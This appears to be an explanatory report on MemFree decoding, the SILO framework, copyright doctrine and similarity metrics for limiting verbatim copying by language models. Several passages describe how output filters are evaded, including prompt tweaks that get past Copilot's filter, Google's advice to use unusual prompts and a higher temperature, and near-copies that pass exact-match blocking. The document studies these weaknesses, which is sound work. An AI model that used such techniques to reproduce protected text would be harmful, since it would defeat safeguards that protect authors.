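# MemFree decoding and the SILO framework: limiting the copying of copyrighted text by language models

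## How language models copy, and what copyright protects

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of text, much of it under copyright, and it sometimes outputs long passages of that text word for word. Authors and publishers have sued developers over such copying, and researchers have looked for technical ways to limit it.

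Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) introduced MemFree decoding in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. MemFree checks a model's output during generation and blocks any word sequence that also occurs in a protected collection. They built it largely to find out what such a block fails to catch. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on text in the public domain or under permissive licences. They kept copyrighted and other risky text in a separate, editable store that the model consults while generating.

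### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens. Logits of 3 for "mat", 2 for "floor" and 1 for "roof" become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Decoding is the step that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "mat". Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick "floor" about one time in four. The program appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new logits for the longer text,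 and the cycle repeats until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

Decoding does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that hold whatever the model has learned. An operator with access to the logits can therefore change the decoding rule without retraining the model. If the rule forbids "mat", its probability drops to zero and the other two rise to about 73 and 27 per cent. MemFree does this when "mat" would complete a forbidden sequence. The sentence then continues with "floor" or "roof", but the model still gives "mat" the same probability as before until the rule is applied.

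### Two routes to copying

Protected text can reach a model's output in two ways, and *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) treats them as separate problems.

One way language models copy text is by memorizing it. During training, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. If the same passage appears often enough, each of its tokens can become by far the most likely to follow the ones before it, and a prompt containing the opening words will lead the model to produce the rest. Ippolito and colleagues note that earlier work had found duplicated text the most likely to be memorized, though rates differ greatly between models and between books. The passage isn't stored in any one place in the weights, and Min and colleagues consider it infeasible to remove a work from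 a trained model without training it again.

The other way a model can copy text is through retrieval. Many systems search the web or a document collection at run time and place what they find in the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then computes its probabilities from a prompt that contains the retrieved passage, so repeating it is often a likely continuation, even if the work was never in the training data.

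Wei and colleagues demonstrated both routes with Llama 2, an openly released model from Meta. For memorization, they trained the model further on a set of news articles and then prompted it with part of an article. In one case it reproduced 123 consecutive words of a report about the death of a baseball pitcher. For retrieval, they used the model without that extra training and put the full article in the prompt. One output repeated 154 consecutive words from a report of a court hearing. These are illustrative examples, not averages, but they show how long an unbroken copy can get by either route.

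Careful selection of training data does not stop a model from copying a passage that a search engine supplies later, an objection that Wei and colleagues raise against SILO. They add that a developer can hardly be certain that all of its "permissive" training text is permissive, since people often post other people's work online. A filter on the output works whether the text comes from the training data or the search engine, but only if the work is on the filter's blocklist.

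### Training on a work, storing it, outputting it

A US copyright owner has the exclusive rights to reproduce, distribute, display, adapt and perform the work (*Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, 2025). Legal questions about these rights can arise well before a language model outputs anything.

Copyright questions first arise in training, because a developer has to copy works to collect and process them. The US Copyright Office concluded that data collection, curation, training and output each implicate owners' rights, according to the law firm Lowenstein's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*. These activities may not infringe those rights, because a defence such as fair use may apply, and courts have begun to rule on whether it does.

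Storing a work is a separate act. A datastore that holds the text of a novel plainly contains a copy of it, but it is much less obvious that a set of weights can be a copy. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) sets out a theory that if suitable prompting makes a model generate a work, the model itself is an infringing copy, even if nobody ever enters the prompt. On this theory, the weights can be a copy even though no reader would find them similar to the work, because the Copyright Act does not require a copy to be directly intelligible to humans. If the theory is right, a filter that stops every infringing output still leaves an infringing copy on the developer's servers.

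MemFree addresses only the copying in a model's output. SILO avoids training on legally risky text but stores that text openly, and the model may still output parts of it. Min and colleagues write that SILO does not entirely remove legal risk, but that its features lower the risk and strengthen a fair use defence when people use them appropriately.

### What US law counts as copying

To prove copying, a copyright owner has to show both access and substantial similarity. Access means the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the work. Without access, even identical words do not infringe. In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the US Supreme Court gave the example of two poets who write the same poem without knowing of each other, and who would both hold a valid copyright.

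Substantial similarity is harder to determine. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes it as a qualitative question, usually decided by a jury, about how an ordinary observer would regard the two works. It concludes that nobody can reliably predict the outcome in close cases. Two rules still help define the limits of substantial similarity, and both matter for software that tries to prevent copying.

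Under the older rule, changing a few words in a copied page of a novel does not excuse the copying. In the Second Circuit's *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), Judge Learned Hand wrote that if copyright covered only the literal text, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". He also explained that any play can be described in more and more general terms until the description is only an idea, which anyone may use. Of the point where this happens, he wrote, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." Nichols, who wrote *Abie's Irish Rose*, lost her case because the film shared with her play only a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish father, the marriage of their children, grandchildren and a reconciliation.

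Non-literal copying takes a work's events, characters or structure but expresses them in different words. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) point out in *COPYBENCH* that infringement law has always covered both literal and non-literal copying, while research on language models had mostly tested for literal copying.

The other rule is that copyright does not protect facts. Feist, a publisher of telephone directories, had copied listings from a local company's white pages, including four fictitious entries the company had planted to catch copyists. The Supreme Court held that no one can own names, towns and telephone numbers, because they are not original to whoever collects them. Copyright does protect an author's wording and an original selection or arrangement of facts. The Court cited an earlier case about President Ford's autobiography, in which Ford could not stop others from copying the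 bare historical facts but could stop them from copying his descriptions of public figures.

An ideal safeguard would therefore suppress an author's expression and leave the information intact. Wei and colleagues give the example of a blocklisted news article that mentions that Barack Obama was the 44th president. The model should not recite the article, but it should still be able to state that fact. Crude measures easily suppress the facts too, because the simplest way to stop a model from repeating an article is to make it worse at producing anything the article contains.

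Some copying is lawful even where the similarity is substantial. Section 107 of the Copyright Act (official text at govinfo) permits fair use for purposes such as criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research. A University of Rochester library guide lists the four factors that courts weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. A use that adds new expression and changes the meaning of the original is more likely to qualify as fair use, while long verbatim excerpts are less likely to. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls preventing such excerpts a crucial first step, though perhaps not a sufficient safeguard. A developer that defends its training as fair use therefore has a reason to care about what its model outputs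 too.

### Similarity scores

Researchers cannot put every output before a jury, so they compute scores that compare an output with the source. The following pair of sentences serves for all the main ones. The source reads:

> The keeper climbed the narrow stairs at dusk and lit the great lamp while grey ships crossed the wide bay.

A model outputs:

> The keeper climbed the steep stairs at dusk and lit the big lamp while dark ships crossed the wide bay.

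Each sentence has 20 words, and they differ in three. The shared words fall into unbroken runs of four, six, two and five.

The longest common run (LCS) is six words, from "stairs" to "lit the". Researchers use it to measure verbatim copying, in either characters or words. The accumulated common runs (ACS) add up every shared run of more than three words, which here gives 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. The run "lamp while" is too short to count, because common two-word and three-word phrases turn up in unrelated texts. A low LCS with a high ACS indicates non-consecutive copying, in which an output takes most of a passage in short exact pieces with small changes between them.

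ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. The version that Wei and colleagues use divides the length of that series by the length of the source. Here the series has 17 words and the source has 20, so the score is 17/20, or 0.85.

BLEU, a measure developed for machine translation, is based on the shares of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the source. Here the shares are 17/20, 13/19, 9/18 and 6/17, and the fourth root of their product gives a BLEU score of about 0.57. BLEU also penalizes outputs shorter than the source, but that does not affect this example. Each changed word breaks up several matching sequences, so BLEU falls faster than ROUGE-L.

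Wei and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) all use LCS to measure the longest unbroken run of copied words. In their appendix, Wei and colleagues expand it as "longest common subsequence", which normally allows gaps, as in ROUGE-L, but their figures are consistent only with an unbroken run. For one output based on a report about a tropical storm, they give an LCS of 18 words and an ACS of 101. The copied runs follow the order of the article, so a subsequence with gaps would contain at least those 101 words. Zhang and colleagues also write "subsequence" and also report LCS figures smaller than their ACS figures. *Anchored Decoding*, by He, Hayase and colleagues, uses the accurate word, "substring".

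Whether an output counts as a copy depends as much on the cutoff as on the formula. Most readers would call the lighthouse sentence a copy, but Ippolito and colleagues would not label it memorized, because they require a BLEU score above 0.75. It would count as literal copying for Chen and colleagues, who require a ROUGE-L score above 0.8, and it would also exceed the ROUGE-L threshold of 0.4 used by He and colleagues. Ippolito and colleagues chose their cutoff by inspecting examples and warn that it may both overcount and undercount memorization.

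These scores do not establish whether a text infringes copyright. A model that recites *Hamlet*, which is in the public domain, scores as high as one that recites a novel published last year, and the scores don't account for licences, access or fair use. They can also miss copying. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (2022) observes that reshuffling or translating a text defeats common ways of comparing strings, and a retelling of a novel's plot in fresh words would score low on all four measures above. Wei and colleagues therefore treat high scores as possible indicators of risky output and leave infringement to case-by-case legal analysis.

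### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and Min and colleagues use it as their main test of whether SILO is any good. One takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the logarithms of those probabilities, reverses the sign, and raises e to the result:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4, as though it had been choosing evenly among four options each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

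Low perplexity is a sign of a capable model when the text was absent from training, but on a passage from the training data it can also be a sign of memorization. A model that has memorized a passage assigns high probability to every token in it. Wei and colleagues therefore built their tests by ranking articles and book chapters by perplexity, hoping to find those that would most easily trigger long copying.

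## Blocking exact matches: GitHub Copilot's filter and MemFree decoding (2021–2022)

GitHub Copilot is a programming assistant that suggests code while a developer types. Its first model, OpenAI's Codex, was trained on public code on GitHub, much of which has licence terms, such as crediting the author. A developer who accepts a copied suggestion may break those terms without knowing it. In 2022 GitHub added an optional filter that hides suggestions matching public code. GitHub had not published Copilot's training data or the filter's exact matching method, so Ippolito and colleagues used MemFree to study this kind of filter on models they could examine.

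### How often Copilot recited public code

Before Copilot had a filter, GitHub (2021) measured how often it recited training code, using 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial with nearly 300 employees. Software first picked out the 473 suggestions that shared a sequence of at least 60 "words" with the training code, where a word could be a name, a bracket or a punctuation mark. An average line of code has about ten of these. The engineer who ran the study then removed repeats, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and code that almost anyone would write the same way. The remaining 41 were recitations in the ordinary sense, or about one per user every ten weeks.

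All 41 matched code in at least ten public files, and 35 matched code in more than a hundred. In one, the model suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a common software licence that appeared more than 700,000 times in its training data. Most recitations came near the start of a file, where the model had little of the developer's own code as context.

The developers in the study worked at GitHub and Microsoft, and GitHub warns that other people's results may differ. Recitation was rare for any one person, but at the same rate, a million weekly users would receive about 100,000 recitations a week. The study ended with a plan to build the same search into Copilot, so that developers could see when a suggestion was a quotation and where it came from, but GitHub released the blocking option first.

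### A filter that rejects the whole suggestion

GitHub introduced that option in June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. The company's FAQ from that year, which Ippolito and colleagues reprint, says that Copilot checked each suggestion together with the code around it and also counted a "near match". Checking the surrounding code makes sense because a short suggestion can complete a long copy that the developer has already begun.

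Ippolito and colleagues tested the filter on a famous function from the video game *Quake* for quickly approximating one divided by the square root of a number. When they entered the function's opening lines, Copilot stopped offering continuations, as GitHub intended, but small changes to the prompt were enough to get around the filter.

Ippolito and colleagues call this general approach retroactive censoring. After the model finishes an output, a program compares it with the training data and, if the two match, discards the output and may run the model again. Another run may not produce different text. Under greedy decoding it gives the same text every time, and sampling helps only a little if the model has memorized the passage well. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.999, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.95. It would then take an average of about 20 complete runs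 to get an output that differs from the source, possibly by only one token.

A missing suggestion matters little to a programmer, who can type the line themselves, but a chatbot user whose response was blocked would get no answer.

Retroactive censoring can also miss partial copies. If the program searches the training data only for the complete output, it will pass an output that copies 40 tokens and then differs in the last ten. Ippolito and colleagues note that models often produce such outputs. Checking every 150-character stretch, as Copilot does, catches more of them but still discards the whole suggestion if one stretch matches.

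### MemFree, step by step

MemFree checks each token before the model's program adds it to the text. It needs a filter that records every n-gram in the protected collection, and it repeats the following steps for each new token:

1. The model computes a logit for every candidate token.
2. The program joins a candidate to the last n − 1 tokens of the text so far, which gives an n-gram.
3. It looks up that n-gram in the filter. If the filter reports a match, the program lowers the candidate's logit to minus infinity, which gives the candidate a probability of zero.
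4. The program chooses the next token from the candidates that remain, by greedy decoding or sampling.

In a toy example with n = 4, each word is one token and the protected sentence is "the cat sat on the mat". The sentence contains three 4-grams: "the cat sat on", "cat sat on the" and "sat on the mat". The text so far is "the cat sat", and the model gives "on" a probability of 90 per cent, "upon" 6 per cent and "beside" 4 per cent. Adding "on" would complete a protected 4-gram, so MemFree blocks it. The probabilities of "upon" and "beside" then rise to 60 and 40 per cent, and greedy decoding picks "upon".

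The next 4-gram, "cat sat upon the", is not in the filter, so "the" passes. "Mat" also passes, because "sat upon the mat" is not in the filter. The output is "the cat sat upon the mat", and its longest unbroken match with the source is three words. With a complete filter, no output can contain a match longer than n − 1 tokens. This guarantee covers only exact matches, so it does not rule out near-copies like this output.

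The program only needs to check the n-gram that ends in the new token, since it has already checked the earlier ones. An n-gram can begin in the prompt, so pasting in the opening of a protected passage may trigger the filter on the first token of the reply. MemFree can't remove protected text from the prompt itself.

MemFree works with any way of choosing tokens. One common method, top-k sampling, draws only from the k most probable candidates. MemFree removes the forbidden candidates before this selection, so the draw still has k permitted tokens. Unlike retroactive censoring, MemFree never throws away a finished text, and the new parts of an output survive even if other parts needed changing.

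### Bloom filters

The GPT-Neo models in these experiments were trained on the Pile, a public text collection of about 800 gigabytes. Searching all of it for every candidate token would be far too slow, so Ippolito and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a data structure described by Burton Bloom in 1970. It records which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves.

A Bloom filter starts as a row of m bits, all 0. To add an n-gram, a program runs it through k hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. The positions look random, but the same n-gram always gives the same ones. To look up an n-gram, the program computes its positions and checks the bits there. If any bit is 0, the n-gram cannot be in the set. If all of them are 1, the n-gram is probably in the set, but other entries may have set the same bits by chance.

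With a row of 12 bits and two hash functions, "the cat sat on" might set bits 3 and 8, "cat sat on the" bits 1 and 8, and "sat on the mat" bits 5 and 11. If "the cat sat upon" maps to bits 3 and 6, it passes because bit 6 is still 0. If "a dog ran home" maps to bits 1 and 5, both are 1, so MemFree blocks the phrase even though it was never added, which is a false positive. False negatives never happen, because adding an n-gram sets all of its bits to 1 and nothing sets them back to 0.

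The size of the filter depends on the number of distinct n-grams, N, and on the false-positive rate, p, that its designer will accept:

m = −N × ln(p) / (ln 2)²

k = (m / N) × ln 2

Both results round up to whole numbers. Ippolito and colleagues accepted a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is about −4.6 and (ln 2)² is about 0.48, so each n-gram takes about 9.6 bits and the filter needs seven hash functions. Storing ten GPT-Neo tokens outright would take 160 bits. At the size the formula gives, about half of the bits are 1, so each position checked for an n-gram that isn't in the set has roughly a one-in-two chance of holding a 1. The chance that all seven positions hold a 1 is about 1 in 128, or a little under 1 per cent.

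A filter with every 10-gram in the Pile took up 40.5 gigabytes. Leaving out rare 10-grams reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes. At 9.6 bits per entry, the two filters hold about 34 billion and 1.3 billion entries, so the smaller one contains about 4 per cent of the distinct 10-grams.

A developer who wanted to protect particular books could build the filter from a blocklist instead of the whole training set, as later comparisons of takedown methods did. A novel of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens and nearly as many 10-grams, which would take up about 156 kilobytes, so a 1.6-gigabyte filter could cover about 10,000 such novels. Adding a book is quick, but removing one from an ordinary Bloom filter requires rebuilding the filter, because other books may share the removed book's bits.

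### Why ten tokens, and why only repeated text

A small n makes the filter block everyday phrases, and a large n lets longer exact copies through. Ippolito and colleagues chose n = 10 after looking at examples, and say that finding the best value would be hard because it isn't clear what the filter should optimize. Ten tokens are about seven or eight English words, or 40 characters, so MemFree at this setting is much stricter than Copilot's 150-character filter and blocks, for example, "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog".

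They also had to decide which n-grams to store. Ideally the filter would contain only text that the model is likely to have memorized. Running the whole training set through the model and keeping the passages it predicts well would find such text, but would take a great deal of computation. Counting repetitions takes much less and is still a guide to what a model has memorized, so for the GPT-Neo experiments they stored only 10-grams that occurred ten or more times in the Pile.

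GitHub's 2021 study gives this cutoff some independent support, since all 41 of its recitations came from code that appeared in at least ten files. But the study covered only one model's code suggestions, and it counted files rather than 10-grams. The cutoff is also less suited to copyright than to memorization research, because an article that appears once in the training data has the same legal protection as one that appears a thousand times.

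### The GPT-Neo tests

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on four GPT-Neo models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. The test set, from earlier work on memorization, had 30,000 excerpts from the Pile, each 150 tokens long. It contained 1,000 excerpts for each of 30 levels of repetition, from about one occurrence to nearly 200. The models received the first 50 tokens of an excerpt as a prompt and generated the next 50 by greedy decoding.

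The largest model reproduced more than 12,000 documents verbatim without a filter and four with MemFree. All four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so the filter did not include them.

If the filter had contained every 10-gram, the count would have been zero by design. The experiment tests how much protection the cutoff loses, which by this measure is almost none. That is a little surprising, because about two fifths of the excerpts in the test set occurred in full fewer than ten times. This is probably partly because a rare passage usually contains some common 10-grams, and blocking any one of them prevents an exact match. False positives also help, since with a 1 per cent chance of one at each token, about 40 per cent of 50-token copies would contain at least one.

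This makes the result weaker than it looks. A continuation that copies 45 tokens in a row and then changes one counts as a success for the filter. If most of a passage's 10-grams are rare, this version of MemFree does not prevent exact runs much longer than nine tokens. Setting a firm limit on verbatim copying of a particular work requires storing all of its n-grams, including the rare ones.

### What MemFree costs

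The lookups are fast. Ippolito and colleagues measured 49.8 milliseconds for 10,000 queries on one processor core, or about five microseconds each. They report an average of 42.1 queries per 50-token output, but this figure probably counts blocked candidates, since 50 tokens would need at least 50 lookups. The most heavily filtered output had 1,111 hits, which would add only about six milliseconds.

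Testing every candidate at every step, as the formal version of the algorithm does, would add about a quarter of a second per token for GPT-Neo, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The code that Ippolito and colleagues published avoids this delay by testing candidates from most to least probable and stopping at the first one that passes. For sampling, a program can draw a token, test it, and draw again if the filter blocks it.

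MemFree usually changes little of the text. It made fewer than five substitutions in most 50-token outputs, even though all the prompts came from the training data. But the filter cannot distinguish an author's expression from a name or a fact. Long names easily reach ten tokens, and forcing a model to misspell or avoid them makes it less useful without protecting anyone's work. The 10-grams it would block include "Paris Saint-Germain F.C.", "Academia de Bellas Artes de San Fernando" and part of a sentence with the title of the Beatles album *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band*.

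To estimate the damage, Ippolito and colleagues took the reference answers from standard benchmarks and looked up their 10-grams in the filter. An answer with a hit is one that a model using MemFree could not give word for word. This is a worst case, because a model can often give a correct answer in other words. The results varied widely:

| Benchmark | Task | Answers with at least one hit | 10-grams with a hit |
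|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Summarizing medical papers | 92.3% | 1.7% |
| BillSum | Summarizing US bills | 88.6% | 3.0% |
| XSum | Summarizing news in one sentence | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Answering questions about a passage | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| MLSum, German | Summarizing news | 58.7% | 2.6% |
| MLSum, Spanish | Summarizing news | 42.3% | 2.2% |
| WebNLG, Russian | Turning data into sentences | 99.6% | 42.9% |

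Ippolito and colleagues attribute the high figures for BillSum and similar tasks to documents that are probably in the Pile. This is plausible for bills, which repeat the full names of statutes, but false positives must also account for a good part of the figures. If the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of 10-grams, an answer with 200 of them has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false positive, even if none of its text is in the filter. On that basis, more than half of the PubMed hits and about a third of the BillSum hits were probably false. One blocked sequence, from a set of summaries of personal anecdotes, was "my freezer and now my home is the bog of", which is very unlikely to have occurred ten times in the Pile.

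Reducing false alarms takes less than a gigabyte of extra memory. By the formula above, a rate of 0.1 per cent would need 14.4 bits per n-gram, and the 1.6-gigabyte filter would grow to 2.4 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues also suggest raising n, or leaving out sources that a developer considers acceptable to repeat, such as Wikipedia and legal documents.

The filter also blocks ordinary phrases in other languages, which is harder to fix. GPT-Neo's vocabulary comes from mostly English text, so it breaks foreign words into many small pieces, and ten tokens may cover only two or three words. In the German test, the blocked sequences included "zum neuen Vorsitzenden" ("as the new chairman"), an ordinary phrase in election reports. Counting words or characters instead of tokens would treat languages more evenly.

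Ippolito and colleagues conclude that MemFree has no observable effect on a model's usefulness. They base this on the number of changed tokens and the overlap with reference answers, but did not report how well a model with MemFree scores on these benchmarks.

### Filters in commercial use in 2026

GitHub, Microsoft and Google describe matching filters in their current documentation that hide, flag or cut off text the model has generated. None of the documents mentions changing token probabilities as MemFree does. Researchers have kept the Bloom filter in later methods, including BloomScrub, which uses one to find copied passages and then has a model rewrite them.

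Copilot's users can still block suggestions that match public code, and the match length is still about 150 characters. Users who allow matches see a reference instead. When a developer accepts a matching suggestion, Copilot records the address of each matching file and its licence, if it finds one. GitHub says such matches occur in under 1 per cent of suggestions. The search covers all public repositories on GitHub, but not private repositories or code hosted elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes the index only every few months. When the referencing feature left its trial phase, GitHub said it allowed 10 to 20 milliseconds for a search through billions of files.

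A match is weak evidence that anyone's rights are affected. GitHub suggests that users test the feature by asking for FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise that many people solve in the same way. GitHub's sample log lists two matching files, one under the GNU General Public License and one with no licence that the software could identify, and neither is necessarily the original.

Blocking matters commercially because GitHub promises to indemnify customers who switch on the filter. It later extended the promise to business customers who allow matches but comply with the licences that Copilot cites. However, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the Block setting does not apply to the Copilot agent that completes programming tasks in the background. The agent leaves matching code in place and highlights it in the session log, so a developer who never opens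 the log will not learn of the match.

Microsoft sells a service that scans the output of any language model for protected text or code. The code check uses GitHub's search with an index that ends on April 6, 2023, so it misses newer code. The text check has separate rules for four kinds of material. It treats more than 200 characters from a news article or more than 11 words of a song's lyrics as harmful. For recipes, it ignores lists of ingredients because copyright barely protects them, but it flags 40 or more characters of anecdotes or creative descriptions. The fourth category, "selected web content", covers only the medical website webmd.com.

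These rules follow the law more closely than a single value of n can, because they make some allowance for the kind of work and for what is original in it. They also count text that is "substantially similar" to a news article, though Microsoft doesn't explain how the service measures this. None of the four categories covers books, even though Microsoft suggests using the service to keep book excerpts out of social media posts.

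Google's Gemini models stop generating when a check finds what Google calls recitation. The cloud documentation describes such a response as "flagged for unauthorized citations", and a newer list of Google's error codes refers to "copyright or recitation restrictions". Google's *Troubleshooting guide* gives no minimum length or list of protected works. In it, Google advises developers who trigger the check to make their prompts as unusual as possible and to raise the temperature, which makes less probable tokens come up more often. Here too, retroactive censoring blocks the most probable output, so the developer has to push the model towards a different one and try again.

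The check can also interfere with legitimate work. On Google's developer forum, a developer named Daniel asked how to avoid it in an application that answers questions about legal documents, and whether putting long passages in the prompt made the check more likely to trigger. Google's coding assistant instead cites the source when it quotes existing code at length, and according to Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works*, users can also choose to block suggestions that match a cited source.

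## Near-copies that pass an exact-match filter (2022)

With a complete filter, MemFree prevents the model from outputting ten consecutive tokens from the protected text. Ippolito and colleagues found that GPT-Neo still wrote passages under this rule that most readers would call copies. The model would change one token and then continue with the protected text. They concluded that even a "perfect" filter of this kind gives a false sense of privacy, a phrase they used in their paper's title.

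### Nine tokens out of every ten

After one changed token, the next n − 1 tokens can all match the source, because every n-gram that ends in one of them still contains the changed token. The token after that would complete an n-gram that matches the source, so MemFree blocks it.

Suppose n is 10, the prompt is a verbatim excerpt from a protected passage, and the model continues it for 50 tokens. The first new token would complete a 10-gram with the last nine tokens of the prompt, so MemFree blocks it and the model outputs a different token. Tokens 2 to 10 then match the source. Token 11 would be the tenth match in a row, so MemFree forces another change there and at tokens 21, 31 and 41. The longest run the output shares with the source is nine tokens, but these runs add up to 45 tokens, or 90 per cent of the continuation.

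This calculation assumes that the filter contains every 10-gram in the passage and that the model returns to the source after each change. If only the first assumption holds, the model can copy at most 90 per cent of the passage, since every stretch of ten tokens must contain a change. Models often don't return to the source. In one published example, the prompt came from a fantasy novel, and after the blocked tokens GPT-Neo wrote different dialogue and never returned to the original. If the filter leaves out rare 10-grams, as the tested one did, the copied share can exceed 90 per cent.

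### Changes that nobody asked for

Many of the changes in the GPT-Neo outputs were trivial. "Wildlife" became "Wildife", "claim" became "claims", and "Quarter" became "quarter". Elsewhere the model changed punctuation or spacing, wrote "&" for "and", or used a synonym, such as "answered" for "said".

MemFree's design makes near-copies likely. When a model has memorized a passage, it gives nearly all the probability to one word, but it can often write that word with more than one series of tokens. If MemFree removes the usual token, the best remaining candidate may be the same word in lower case or with a letter missing. The model then predicts the next token from all the text so far, and one typo among a hundred tokens barely affects that prediction, so the memorized continuation is still the most probable.

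Copilot produced similar near-copies with its blocking filter switched on. Given the opening of a text that is common in public code, it continued the text with small errors, including misspellings and stray capitals in the GNU General Public License. Some outputs differed from the source only in whitespace, even though GitHub said its filter ignored whitespace. Ippolito and colleagues suspect that the model had replaced tabs with spaces. Exact-match filters are also weak against users who cause such changes deliberately.

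### Counting approximate memorization

Ippolito and colleagues call a continuation approximately memorized if its BLEU score is above 0.75. On GPT-Neo without a filter, this rule found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching.

If BLEU counts tokens, the continuation with 45 copied tokens just meets this definition. The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-token sequences are 45/50, 40/49, 35/48 and 30/47, which gives a score of about 0.76. Changing a sixth token would lower the score below 0.75. The closest copy that a complete filter allows therefore counts as memorized under the definition that MemFree's designers use.

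Ippolito and colleagues do not say whether they computed BLEU over tokens, words or characters. They may have used characters, because they give one altered pop lyric a score of 0.79, and it would score under 0.5 if BLEU counted whole words. If they used characters, the lighthouse sentence from the first section would score about 0.83 instead of 0.57, which is high enough to count as memorized.

With MemFree on, the average BLEU score stayed near 0.6 for all four model sizes, although larger models copy more without a filter. That average doesn't describe a typical output, because it combines near-copies with continuations that barely resemble the source. The test set also contained far more repeated text than ordinary use would involve. MemFree was slightly less effective on Pythia, another family of models trained on the Pile.

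A complete filter would have forced at least five changes in a full copy, but most outputs had fewer. In those, either the model had departed from the source on its own or the filter lacked some of the passage's 10-grams. Missing 10-grams explain some of the closest matches. One output, a notice about reserved seats at a gaming event, matched its source exactly. Many of the others were lists of numbers, which matter little for copyright.

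In 0.16 per cent of samples, MemFree raised the similarity to the source by more than 0.1. This can happen when the model would otherwise have produced some other common text. If MemFree blocks that text, the next most probable continuation may be the one in the source.

Newer models show the same gap between exact and near-exact copying. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, on 10,000 Wikipedia excerpts from that data. Under greedy decoding, the largest version reproduced 0.61 per cent of the 50-token continuations exactly and 1.62 per cent with at most five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. MemFree also forces five edits in 50 tokens in the example above, so its output would count as a near-copy by this measure.

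They also tested Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby* and estimated how likely the model was to produce each continuation. For the largest version, 1,606 sequences passed their threshold of one chance in a thousand only when they counted near-copies. For 1,289 of these, the model could not produce the exact text under the sampling method they used. The near-copies typically differed from the exact text by a space beside a dash or a variant spelling, perhaps because the model was trained on several editions. A filter built from one edition would miss many of the 10-grams in another.

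### Why "a false sense of privacy"

The argument is mainly that testing a filter with the same rule it enforces will always show that it works. By the exact-match count, MemFree had nearly solved the problem for GPT-Neo, but the BLEU scores show that many outputs were still close to the source.

The difference between an exact copy and a near-copy hardly matters for privacy, because a paragraph that gives a person's name and illness reveals just as much with a typo in every line. Copyright law treats near-copies similarly, since Judge Hand's rule about "immaterial variations" covers a page with one altered word in each line.

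Ippolito and colleagues call exact-match filters necessary but not sufficient, and they still regard exact matching as an efficient and indisputable test for memorization. MemFree also reduced similarity, most of all for heavily repeated text. They warn that a developer or customer may take the absence of exact matches as proof that the model is not copying.

### The cost of a looser match

Making n smaller catches more near-copies. Wei and colleagues tried three values of n with Llama 2 and measured how well the model could still answer questions about blocklisted news articles. The F1 score in the table measures how much the words in its answers overlap with those in the correct answers, and 100 is a perfect score. The copied shares follow from the arithmetic above.

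| n | Longest exact run | Largest share copied | F1 score on facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No limit | 100% | 53.9 |
| 24 | 23 | 96% | 53.9 |
| 12 | 11 | 92% | 53.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 83% | 47.3 |

Reducing n from 24 to 6 lowers the maximum copied share by only 13 percentage points, and it lowers the model's score on facts by about an eighth. The margin of error is about three points, so the difference between n = 12 and n = 24 may be noise, but the drop at n = 6 is probably real.

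MemFree's forced changes can also introduce errors into facts and figures, which copyright does not protect. In a news report about a tropical storm, MemFree turned "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" into "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season" but left most of the journalist's protected phrasing in place. In a general reasoning test, it changed the answer to an arithmetic problem about a start-up from $12,000 to "$12,00", even though the filter contained news articles.

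A short match is also weak evidence of copying. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written after its training ended. The model completed the next ten tokens exactly for about 7.5 per cent of the first group and 1.8 per cent of the second. It can't have memorized the second group, so predictable wording alone could account for about a quarter of the matches in the first. At 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74 per cent and almost zero.

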